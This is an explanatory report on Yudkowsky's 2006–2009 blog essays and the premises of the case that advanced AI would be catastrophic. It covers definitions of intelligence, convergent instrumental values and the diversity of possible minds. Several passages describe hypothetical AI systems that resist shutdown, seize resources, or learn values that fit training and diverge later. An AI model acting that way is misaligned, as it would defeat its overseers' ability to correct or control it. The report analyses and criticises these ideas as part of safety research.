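# Rationalist essays of 2006–2009 and the premises of the case for AI doom

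## The blogs, their authors and the argument they were building

Between 2006 and 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published hundreds of short essays on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Most are about how people reason and where they go wrong; others explain evolution, probability, ethics or the ways a mind could work. Many also contribute to a single argument about AI. The argument is that a machine much more capable than any human would pursue ends of no value to humans unless its makers first did something very difficult, and that humanity would not get a second try. Yudkowsky and others have since used these premises in books and lists of arguments to claim that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone.

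### The institute and the two blogs

Yudkowsky was working on AI before the blogs began. In July 2000, aged twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. ("Singularity" is a loose name for the moment when smarter-than-human machines begin to drive events.) The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the nonprofit's stated purpose until 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice carried by the Foresight Institute in 2001, Yudkowsky said the long-term aim was to bring about the Singularity directly, and that the institute's current work was analysis and outreach to other AI projects.

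According to the same timeline, Yudkowsky realized between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. On his website he now asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happens to have his name. That includes his first long treatment of benevolent AI, from June 2001, so the blog essays are a better guide than the early papers to the position he later defended.

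The institute kept its original name throughout the blogging years. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, after Singularity University bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. MIRI (2013) said it changed its name because the two organizations' names were too easy to confuse.

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog connected with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice from that week, lists the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Hal Finney, Peter McCluskey and Yudkowsky among the blog's founders. The blog's *About* page gave its theme as how to move beliefs "closer to reality" despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and the belief that one has already corrected for such biases. A few dozen people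 wrote for it, but Yudkowsky and Hanson, who taught at George Mason University, wrote most of the posts. The early posts rarely discussed AI; the ones listed in LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias* article deal with prediction markets, disagreement, overconfident managers and the politics of academics. Yudkowsky's first post, on 22 November, compared rationality to a martial art that one can train.

In August 2007 Yudkowsky began to post every day, planning to use the posts as raw material for a book. In *Why I'm Blooking*, he admitted that he was slow to write formal papers. One took four months of full-time work because he kept rereading and adjusting what he had already written, whereas he could write most emails about as fast as he could type. A daily deadline forced him to let go of each post after an hour, or three hours. On a web page that he later updated, Yudkowsky (2008) says that he kept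 this up until May 2009 and drew around a quarter of a million page views a month. He also calls the material "heavily interdependent" and links to a graph of which posts depend on which. Anyone who wants to know exactly what he claimed has to allow for the fact that the posts are quickly written drafts, and that one that looks complete will often assume a dozen earlier ones.

Yudkowsky used these posts as the initial content for LessWrong, a community blog where readers could write their own posts and vote on each other's. A test version went up in February 2009, and the *Timeline of the rationality community* says posting opened on 5 March. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias, which became his personal blog. Oddly, given the essays' purpose, Yudkowsky banned discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence on the new site until the end of April 2009, according to LessWrong's *Topic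 that must not be named*. In 2015 his institute collected the essays in a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, arranged in thematic "sequences", and many readers know the whole body of work by that name.

### Why bias, evolution and AI appeared side by side

Yudkowsky wrote about rationality partly to recruit people. In 2003 he told a mailing list of people interested in superintelligent AI that he planned a book on rationality to attract talent to the institute. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* gives a similar reason for the later blogging. He had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, so he began teaching the reasoning skills that such research needs, hoping to find people who could do it. He also thought that donors and volunteers would keep choosing causes with more immediate appeal until they understood, for instance, how poorly human feelings respond to the size of a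 problem. In the 2015 preface to *Rationality*, he said that he had written to help people solve "big, difficult, important problems", and he counted the essays' neglect of everyday life among his mistakes.

The AI argument also depended on the other essays. Yudkowsky said so most plainly in *Value is Fragile*, posted on 29 January 2009, which argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that has reliably inherited human morals in detail. He wrote that this claim relied on more of his posts than any other statement did, and that defending it properly would take him back through "75% of my Overcoming Bias posts".

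The essay's treatment of boredom shows why so much background could be necessary. Yudkowsky thought boredom was a peculiarity of humans, though many people would expect any intelligent being to tire of repetition. To see why he thought so, a reader needs ideas from both evolutionary biology and AI that he had spent months explaining. Natural selection, which does not plan, gave humans drives that had helped their ancestors reproduce, and humans act on these drives without caring about reproduction as such. So people want novelty for its own sake, although the taste for it began as a useful means of finding better food or mates. The idea from AI is the trade-off between exploration, which means trying new options, and exploitation, which means using the best one found so far. A machine with a fixed goal has reason to explore only as much as that serves the goal, after which it can repeat its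 best option forever.

Bias mattered to the argument because Yudkowsky believed that people propose bad answers to this problem very quickly. *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a reader's summary of the essays, recounts that people kept offering him an "amazingly simple utility function" for an AI, one short goal that was supposed to make everything turn out well. He replied with an example from the history of evolutionary biology, in which researchers had once expected natural selection to produce the restrained, group-minded behavior they themselves wanted to see.

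The same pairing occurs in two chapters he drafted in 2006, before the blog began, for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. One covers cognitive biases that may distort judgment of global risks, and the other covers artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in those risks. The chapters are more orderly than the posts, and an academic press published them, but they predate nearly all the essays on value, so neither the chapters nor the posts can replace the other.

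The essays that matter most for the argument are these:

- November 2006, "The Martial Art of Rationality": good reasoning as a trainable skill.
- July 2007, "The Power of Intelligence", on the institute's own blog: what intelligence has allowed humans to do.
- November 2007, "Thou Art Godshatter": how evolution left humans with many separate desires.
- November 2007, "Terminal Values and Instrumental Values": ends, means and the confusion between them.
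- November 2007, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes": a machine that grants wishes, and what a short wish leaves out.
- December 2007, "Fake Utility Functions": against giving an AI one simple goal.
- June 2008, "The Design Space of Minds-in-General": how small a part of the possible minds human minds are.
- August 2008, "Magical Categories": the trouble with teaching a machine a concept from examples.
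- October 2008, "Measuring Optimization Power": a way to put a number on how well a system gets what it wants.
- November and December 2008: a debate with Hanson on whether an AI could improve itself very suddenly, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, later collected.
- January 2009, "Value is Fragile": the conclusion that the earlier posts on value were leading to.

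### The vocabulary

*Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's name for a very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity. The term can be misread as a description of manners, and Hanson used it during their debate to mean a competitor that does not dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that he used "unFriendly" to refer to "terminal values and to final behaviors". A mind more powerful than every other could therefore still be Friendly, just as a patient under anesthesia can be safe in a surgeon's complete power because of what the surgeon wants to happen.

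A *superintelligence* is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can't do anything else. A superintelligence would have a comparable lead in running a company, designing a drug, planning a military campaign and persuading a stranger.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. Someone choosing where to eat might give curry 10, pasta 6 and going hungry 0. Since the world is uncertain, she also needs a way to compare gambles. An *expected utility maximizer* weighs the number for each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and always picks the action with the highest total:

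$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ an outcome, $P(o\mid a)$ the probability of that outcome given the action, and $U(o)$ its utility. Suppose she is certain to get pasta, but the curry house has only an even chance of a free table, and everything else will have closed by the time she finds out. Curry is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, less than the 6 for pasta, so she eats pasta. If the chance of a table rises to 70 percent, curry is worth 7 and she tries the curry house.

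The formula allows any outcome to be assigned a high number. Yudkowsky's stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose utility function counts paperclips, so it takes whichever action leads to the most of them. It need not be stupid or malicious. It may fully understand that people object, but their objection affects its choice only if it changes the number of paperclips.

*Terminal values* are what an agent wants for its own sake, and *instrumental values* are what it wants only as a means. A woman who takes the bus to see her sister values the bus instrumentally and the visit terminally, or at least closer to it. If her sister moves in next door, she no longer needs the bus but still wants to visit. Yudkowsky treated his own project, Friendly AI, as instrumental. According to a summary of an essay from February 2009, reposted by the LessWrong user MinibearRex (2013), the cause that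 drives him is a future much better than the present, not Friendly AI as such.

### The argument in seven premises

Yudkowsky never set out the argument from beginning to end in these years, and his critics soon complained about it. In "Value is Fragile" he conceded that the full case existed only as a tangle of posts: "Some week I may try to write up the whole diagram". The numbered list below is a reconstruction from his claims. This report chose the order and the division into seven, and another reader might merge two of the claims or split one.

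1. Intelligence is the power to steer the world toward some outcomes and away from others, and that power can serve almost any goal. Great capability does not bring good aims with it.
2. Human values are neither universal nor simple. They come from the particular evolutionary history of one species, other minds need not share them, and they have no short description.
3. An instruction that omits part of what people value is unsafe in the hands of a strong optimizer, which will sacrifice whatever the instruction fails to mention if that helps to fulfill the rest.
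4. Near misses lose most of the value. A goal system that contains almost all of human values, but lacks or distorts one important part, can still produce a future that is worth next to nothing.
5. Labeled examples do not transmit values. Many different rules fit the same set of examples, and a machine may learn one that agrees with its teachers during training and departs from them later.
6. AI capability can rise very fast, from roughly human level to far beyond it, before anyone has time to notice and correct mistakes.
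7. The first attempt must therefore succeed, and humans reason too badly, in ways that psychologists have documented, to be relied on to make it succeed.

The premises support one another because each rules out a different way that AI might turn out well. If intelligence brought good aims with it, nobody would need to describe human values to a machine, since a clever enough machine would arrive at them anyway. If the values were simple, a programmer could write them down. If a rough approximation of them preserved most of what matters, an incomplete description or a slightly wrong lesson from examples would make the future worse, but still good. If capability grew slowly, engineers could build a flawed system, watch it go wrong and repair it, which is how most technologies became safe. The work on human bias counters the hope that people will see the difficulty in time and take enough care.

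Yudkowsky drew a less bleak conclusion from all this in 2009 than he does now. He wrote that "we can't relax our grip on the future" and still end up with anything of value. That is a reason to build a Friendly AI before someone builds an unfriendly one. Two years later he still hoped to solve the mathematics of an AI that rewrites itself without changing its goals, and then to build one.

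## Intelligence defined as the power to steer outcomes

Whether a very capable mind could pursue almost any goal depends partly on what "capable" means. In September and October 2008, Yudkowsky tried in four posts to define the word without reference to human minds. In the first, *Optimization*, he considered every possible arrangement of the roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms in a Toyota Corolla. Hardly any of these arrangements would be a vehicle, and most of the vehicles would suit a driver less well than the Corolla does. Its designers had therefore hit a tiny target in an enormous space. Yudkowsky called anything that does this an optimization process, whether it is an engineer, a chess program or natural selection.

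### Counting in bits

His measure requires a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from the agent's point of view, and some way of saying how large a set of outcomes is. If there are finitely many outcomes, one can simply count them. Take the outcome that the agent achieved, count every outcome that ranks at least as high (including that one), and divide by the total. The result is the probability that a random pick would have done equally well. In *Measuring Optimization Power* Yudkowsky converted this probability into bits by taking a logarithm:

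$$OP(x)=-\log_2\frac{\#\{o : o\succeq x\}}{N}$$

Here $x$ is the outcome achieved, $N$ is the number of possible outcomes, and $o\succeq x$ means that $o$ ranks at least as high as $x$. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as $x$, so 20 bits correspond to about one chance in a million.

Suppose a gardener can plant a flower bed in 1,024 ways and manages the third best by her own ranking. Three of the 1,024 outcomes are at least that good, so she scores −log<sub>2</sub>(3/1,024), or about 8.4 bits. Now a neighbor describes the possibilities more finely. He splits each of the 1,021 worse layouts into 1,000 variants, which differ only in how the soil crumbles between the plants, and leaves the three best layouts whole. That makes 1,021,003 outcomes, still with only three at least as good as hers, and her score jumps to about 18.4 bits. She has planted the same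 bed with the same effort. If he had split the three best layouts and left the others alone, she would have scored 0.4. (Splitting all 1,024 in the same way changes nothing, since only the proportions matter.)

So the number depends on the choice of outcome space as well as on the gardener. One can compare two agents that face the same list of outcomes, but saying that an AI has 200 bits of optimization power means nothing until someone has chosen the list, and no list is given in nature. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody could calculate exact figures for most real problems. He treated the measure as an ideal that practical methods approximate, much as practical reasoning approximates exact probability theory. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the measure is hard to compute, but a weaker one to the flower bed example, where both calculations are exact and give different results.

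This probably doesn't undermine the argument about AI, which requires only the rough claim that some systems reliably bring about outcomes that would otherwise be very rare. A claim about how much more intelligent one system is than another would need a firmer basis.

### Why the definition also mentions resources and domains

Measuring an agent's optimization power in bits does not show whether the agent is clever or just rich. Hanson immediately pointed out in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* that wealth and power also let people achieve otherwise unlikely things. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw optimization power. His full definition was "efficient cross-domain optimization", which he defended in a post the next day.

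Yudkowsky included "efficient" partly because of evolution. Natural selection produced the butterfly, which no engineer can yet build, so judged by power alone, natural selection looks brilliant. But it needed billions of years and an immense number of failed organisms, and Yudkowsky thought human engineers would do far better given as much time and as many failures. The word also helps address a reader's objection that, on this definition, a man who loses his limbs becomes less intelligent. Yudkowsky (2008) replied in the comments on *Optimization* that the man becomes less powerful, and that if he can still shape the world as he wishes without limbs, he must be very intelligent.

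"Cross-domain" was meant to exclude systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job, whereas a human who has watched both might build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, similarly, could do nothing outside chess. If the rules had allowed it, Kasparov could have won by kicking the computer off the table, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen or prevented that. Yudkowsky made the same point about a tiger, which will follow a man who runs and wait under the tree he climbs, but has no defense against poisoned meat. Breadth matters more than efficiency for the AI argument, because the fear is that humans will be as defenseless against AI as the tiger is against humans.

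Yudkowsky had suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, but Hanson thought this made little sense. He proposed that Yudkowsky borrow the economist's production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs. Yudkowsky took up the suggestion in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, where he admitted that his own division was "handwaving". He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion operations, yet he suspected that the second was better designed. Arithmetic supports his suspicion, since blind guessing would need about a trillion tries to hit a 40-bit target but about a trillion trillion to hit an 80-bit one.

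He nevertheless doubted that economics could supply the missing measure. Economists compare different goods by their prices, but someone has to set those prices, and a society with stupid hedge funds will set them badly. Ideas and designs are also hard to add up, because a second copy of a file is worth almost nothing. He also wanted a definition that could compare minds with different goals, which average utility can't do, because adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, doesn't change its preferences. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind counts as more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of minds can't be ranked.

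### Legg and Hutter's alternative

A more formal definition already existed. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and tried to capture what they had in common: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent is $\pi$ and the environment is $\mu$. The set $E$ contains every environment whose behavior a computer program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight that halves with every extra bit of description, then adds up the results. An environment that takes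 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

The weights favor simple environments because Legg and Hutter regarded Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as part of intelligence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and predicts 58. Deep Blue does badly on this measure because it plays superbly in one complex environment, which has a tiny weight, and fails in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best.

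This defines breadth exactly, which Yudkowsky's phrase does not. But nobody can compute $K$, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, so a practical test could only approximate the score. The definition also has a milder form of the flower-bed problem, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but 20 extra bits would cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for any reasonable choice of language.

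The two definitions differ in how they treat resources and goals. Legg and Hutter's formula does not account for the computing resources an agent uses, and the agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical design by Hutter that weighs every possible environment and future and that no computer could run. Their agent also receives its goal from outside, as a stream of rewards, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to infer the goal from what the agent does. An argument about machines with unwelcome goals of their own needs a definition like Yudkowsky's.

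### Easy problems with enormous scores

Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also criticized Yudkowsky's measure in the comments on *Optimization*. He pointed out that a target's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. If the space slopes smoothly toward the best point, a very simple program can reach it, however vast the space is. A larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if nothing in the space points toward it. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of finding the point closest to the origin. Enlarging the space raises the score without limit but never makes the problem harder. Legg concluded that a trivial algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

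A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* made the same complaint with a numerical example. The task is to output 10 million bits in which no two neighboring bits differ. Only two of the 2<sup>10,000,000</sup> possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so a program that prints either one exerts 9,999,999 bits of optimization power, though it needs only a few lines of code. Producing 10 million bits that play as a pleasant song scores lower, because many more strings qualify, but it seems much harder.

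Yudkowsky answered that the string problem looks easy only because the reader has already found the short program that solves it. For a searcher who tries random strings and learns only whether each one passes, the strings are harder to find than the songs. He wanted to separate how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power the solution exerts and how much intelligence went into it. This is consistent, but he gives up much of what he proposed in the first post, where he had offered bits as a way to quantify "the power of a mind". Legg's objection to that proposal seems right. Only efficiency and breadth can distinguish the songwriter from the program that prints zeros, and Yudkowsky could not quantify either.

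Later writers on the same forum tried to repair the measure. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count of outcomes with a default probability, which is the chance of a result at least this good if the agent had done nothing or had taken some standard action. The neighbor can then no longer change the gardener's score by splitting a bad layout into 1,000 variants. The variants share the layout's original probability, so the score stays at 8.4 bits. But someone has to supply the default probabilities, and a commenter objected that working these out "is the entire problem, basically". A default distribution that reflects how much easier it is to get a taco in Berkeley than in a desert already contains most of what the measure was meant to be used to find.

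The same post looks for a version that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking leaves out, and it rejects two candidates. The first is the share of default expected utility, counted upward from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This share changes if someone adds an imaginary catastrophe with zero probability to the list of outcomes. The second comes from work by John Wentworth, who showed that one can translate maximizing utility into minimizing the length of a description. One unit of utility then becomes one bit, but utility has no natural unit, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits without changing the preferences.

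### From any goal to the same means

The AI argument mainly uses this definition without putting numbers on intelligence. First, the definition answers a familiar objection, that a machine only follows its program and so is not really intelligent. Yudkowsky wrote in *Optimization* that if the machine's outputs break into computer networks, build molecular machinery and wipe out humanity, "you are still dead". How strongly a system steers outcomes matters for safety, whether or not a philosopher would call it intelligent.

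The definition also leaves the goal open. The preference ordering is an input to the formula, and the arithmetic is the same whether a gardener ranks flower beds by scent or by number of slugs. This makes it easy to describe a very capable system with a worthless aim, such as the paperclip maximizer, but doesn't show that one is likely. People build AI with particular methods, purposes and data, all of which may favor some goals over others. The definition only rules out the objection that a truly intelligent system would know better than to pursue a worthless aim. In 2008, Yudkowsky claimed only that some possible minds will steer the future into regions that are not good.

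Yudkowsky thought that some of a capable AI's behavior could be predicted even if its goal could be almost anything. Someone who found an alien machine in space, he wrote, might notice that its cables were superb superconductors without knowing what the electricity was for. Moving power efficiently is useful for so many ends that the cables would be evidence of a designer without revealing the designer's purpose. He called such widely useful means convergent instrumental values. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro developed the idea into a claim that most goals give an AI system reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, even if it values neither for its own sake. A robot that wants as many flower beds as possible will get fewer of them if someone switches it off. More land and money would give it more possible futures to choose from, and adding options never makes the best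 one worse.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this reasoning proves much less than people have assumed. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he separates three claims. The first is that some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would actually pursue those things. The third, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue them so far as to permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

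Several authors have tried to close the gap with mathematics, and Thorstad examines whether they succeed. One early model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, divides the universe into regions. A superintelligent agent adds up the utility of all the regions and moves resources between them. The agent is willing to drain any region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so if it expects more utility from using the resources elsewhere. Other theorems show that agents tend to keep their options open or avoid shutdown, but this is much weaker than showing that they take over. Thorstad also objects that such theorems assume very little about the people who design the system. He cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting that, with so few assumptions, agents converge only on keeping their options open, preserving their present goals and leaving less to chance.

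Thorstad's objection is sound as far as it goes, but his bank example works because his other values count against the robbery. Yudkowsky would agree that an AI with full human values would behave well. He uses his other premises to argue that an AI will probably lack those values, and the agent in the regional model drains a region because it doesn't care what happens there. The dispute is therefore more about what other goals the system has than about whether power is useful. Omohundro's claim doesn't settle what those goals are, so the case for doom can't rest on that claim alone.

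### Steering without one stable set of preferences

The measure assumes that the system has a preference ordering, so it can't be used to prove that one exists. Hanson commented on Yudkowsky's post that, without some limit on which preferences are plausible, one could explain any behavior as the optimization of something. For example, if 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, perhaps a mind wanted exactly that sequence.

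Yudkowsky replied that attributing goals to something is useful only if it makes predictions shorter. Stating that a mind wanted this particular sequence takes about as many bits as stating the sequence itself. A spectator who can't foresee any of Deep Blue's moves, however, can still predict that it will win, and "it is trying to win" is a very short description. He added that the things people usefully call optimizers have preferences that last longer than the period in which they are observed.

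In other cases no ordering exists. Yudkowsky mentioned gene variants in which A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A. One cannot count the outcomes "at least as good as A" when the ranking is circular, and he said that such a system is not optimizing while it cycles. A commenter, Lara Foster, thought people behave in much the same way. Her example was a man who leaves a free and precarious life for a secure job, finds security dull, and longs for his old life. Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, doubted that this was a true circle, since the man makes each judgment at a different time and in different circumstances.

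Yudkowsky conceded elsewhere that neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions, and that calling them optimization processes is an approximation. Yet both have steered the world very powerfully. When a reader asked how much credit for a car should go to the man who builds it, Yudkowsky answered that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, which is why he spoke of optimization processes and not just of optimizers. An economy has no single ranking of outcomes. A process can therefore steer outcomes powerfully without one coherent set of preferences, and evidence that an AI is very capable is not by itself evidence that it has a fixed goal.

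A language model that books a flight for one user and repairs a program for another hits a small target each time, but the users chose the targets. The model scores high on each task relative to that user's ranking of outcomes. Neither these scores nor the way the model was trained reveals whether it has a ranking of its own that persists from one conversation to the next. Thorstad points out that a system need not come to internally optimize the function it is rewarded for during training, and that philosophers disagree about whether trained systems will internally optimize anything at all.

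Experiments can address this more directly than measures of capability can. A researcher could ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, fit a ranking to its choices and look for circular preferences. She would then have to check that the ranking stays the same when she rewords the questions or swaps the order of the options. Even perfectly consistent answers would only show how the model answers questions, so she would also need to test whether the ranking predicts what the model does when it can act on its preferences but would do its assigned task less well as a result.

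A negative result would not remove the danger entirely. Omohundro's reasoning requires only a goal that lasts as long as the plan. An agent told to finish a piece of work by Friday has some reason to secure computing power and avoid being switched off before then, even if it wants something different on Monday. But a system that gathers power over months or years, against the wishes of its makers and across thousands of unrelated tasks, would need preferences that stay stable for that long.

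## Why human values were held to be neither universal nor simple

If a capable system could pursue almost any goal, what it does pursue depends on where its values came from. Human values came from natural selection, and Yudkowsky concluded from this that they are neither universal nor simple. These two claims are independent, since a species could have values that no one else shares but that can be described briefly.

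### Humans as a dot on a map

The idea of a space of possible minds predates the blogs, and Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, traces it to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman. Yudkowsky published his version, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, in June 2008 in response to people who kept asking him what AIs would be like. He thought this was a trick question because it treats AIs as one kind of thing, and he compared having a word for AI to having a word for "everything that isn't a duck".

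He asked readers to picture a map of possible minds on which all humans fit into a tiny dot, since the members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much in design. Around the dot lie minds that are smarter than people but still recognizably people, then whatever those minds could grow into, and then every other possible mind. Natural selection is not on the map, because it optimizes without being a mind. People find it hard to notice how small the human dot is. LessWrong's article *Mind Design Space* points out that people can safely assume a stranger gets angry, sees, hears and speaks a language, so it is easy to mistake these traits for features of minds in general.

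Yudkowsky backed the map with a counting argument. About 2 to the trillionth power minds can be specified in a trillion bits or less, and each is a chance for "all minds do X" to be false and for "at least one mind does X" to be true. He therefore distrusted anyone who said that all minds do something, or that none do.

The huge number of possible minds is weaker evidence against universal values than it seems. However many minds there are, none will find two smaller whole numbers whose product is 7. Yudkowsky allowed for this by saying that some mind has almost any *logically consistent* property one can imagine. But someone who believes that fully understanding morality makes a mind good will say that a brilliant mind indifferent to morality is not logically consistent, and the number of possible minds doesn't refute that belief.

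The count also doesn't show which minds people will build. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay for discussion, a reader called stcredzero asked about a much smaller set, the AIs that human civilization could invent in the near future. *Counting Arguments and AI* makes the related complaint that the size of a space doesn't matter if the space is smooth enough for a search to move uphill. People can write to each other, for example, even though nearly every string of letters is gibberish.

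### Arguments and the minds that hear them

Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to hope, as many people do, that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is right even if its makers didn't tell it. He later listed his 1996 self among those who had made this mistake. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, from June 2008, he blamed it on people thinking of programming as giving instructions to a little person inside the computer, who decides whether they make sense. One of his examples is a student whose program printed a total before calculating it. When his tutor pointed this out, the student said that the right solution was logical and the computer should reorder the instructions. The computer couldn't do this because there was nobody inside it to see the logic. The same holds for an AI that can rewrite its own code, because any changes it makes follow from the code and data it started with.

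Nine days later, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky applied this to moral persuasion. He imagined a mind with a transistor that outputs +3 volts at the moment it accepts some argument. A second mind is nearly identical but has a trapdoor under the transistor. At the same moment, a little gray man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so the second mind rejects the argument. This breaks no law of physics and could be done for any argument. Whether an argument is compelling therefore depends on the mind that hears it.

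Yudkowsky accepted that even outside ethics, no argument persuades every possible mind, since a mind could be made to reject 2 + 2 = 4. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A mind with ordinary starting assumptions gives the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red. Another mind can start from different beliefs about the barrel, follow the rules of probability correctly, and arrive at 2/7. Stripping away every assumption wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it would leave something as unable to reason as a rock, rather than an ideally open-minded philosopher. He concluded that objectivity, whatever it is, can't be the power to persuade every physically possible mind.

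A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can grant all of this. She claims only that *capable* minds converge on moral truth, much as they converge on arithmetic. But capable minds have an obvious reason to get arithmetic right, since errors hinder whatever they are trying to do. While a paperclip maximizer that miscounts will end up with fewer paperclips, being unmoved by the wrongness of cruelty does not reduce its total, except where others are strong enough to punish it.

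That seems a good reason to doubt convergence, though not a proof. Some realists hold that nobody can fully grasp a moral reason without being moved by it. The trapdoor example doesn't refute them, because it assumes that a mind can understand a reason and not respond to it.

Even if many minds converged on the same values, those values might not be ones people would welcome. One reader, commenting on *Anthropomorphic Optimism* in 2008, argued that if the structure of the universe implied objective values, a significant fraction of possible minds would approximate them. But he expected those values to differ greatly from what most people care about, and doubted they would include romance or raising children.

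The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may turn out more moral than people, citing evidence that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a chapter from Yudkowsky's institute, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) reply that human brains and societies may produce this correlation, and that a machine need not have either.

### The pebble sorters

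In August 2008, Yudkowsky turned Hall's kind of reasoning into a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. It describes a species that cares above all about making pebble heaps of the correct size and scattering incorrect ones. They accept heaps of 23 and 29, but none of them can explain what makes a heap correct. Many imitated an ancient leader's heap of 91, but later generations condemned it. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, and the war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19.

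The reader can see that the pebble sorters like prime numbers, but the pebble sorters can't. (91 is 7 × 13, and 1,957 is 19 × 103.) When they are about to build self-improving AI, most of them see no danger. They reason that better-educated civilizations have always made better heaps, while their closest animal relatives manage only heaps of 2 or 3 and fish make none, so a superintelligence would surely see at a glance that 8 is incorrect.

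A reader of *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* objected that a superintelligence could easily spot that the correct sizes are primes, so if the pebble sorters programmed it to make "correct" heaps, they would get what they wanted. Another reader replied in the comments that the objector could also tell that 8 is incorrect, and asked whether he would now dedicate his life to sorting pebbles. The objector is right that a capable mind would recognize the pattern, but he assumes that the pebble sorters have already programmed the AI to act on it, which they think they don't need to do.

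### Restrained foxes and cannibal beetles

Six days before the parable, Yudkowsky had named this kind of mistake in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*. He described the brain as a search process that produces plans its owner would like, and that is efficient because it never considers most of the plans its owner would hate. When people use it to predict a process that ranks outcomes differently, they come up with a result that appeals to them and then find reasons why the other process would choose it. These reasons may be sophisticated, and they make it harder to see where the conclusion came from.

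His main example, which he had told in November 2007 in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, comes from biology. Before 1966 several biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, believed that predators hold back their breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. They thought groups with this restraint would outlast groups without it. But if some foxes have fewer cubs, the other foxes' cubs will happily eat the spared rabbits. A gene for restraint can spread only if the benefit goes mostly to animals that also carry it. Yudkowsky gave the condition as

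$$\frac{C}{B}<F_{ST}$$

where $C$ is the cost to the restrained animal, $B$ is the benefit to its neighbors, and $F_{ST}$ is the average relatedness between an animal and a randomly chosen neighbor. If restraint costs a fox one cub and saves four cubs among its neighbors, the average neighbor must be more closely related to it than a half-sibling is. Yudkowsky also cited a simulation in which altruists paid 3 percent of their fitness and a purely altruistic group was twice as fit as a purely selfish one. With 25 animals in a group, altruists and selfish animals coexisted. With 50 in a group, or a cost of 6 percent, the altruists died out.

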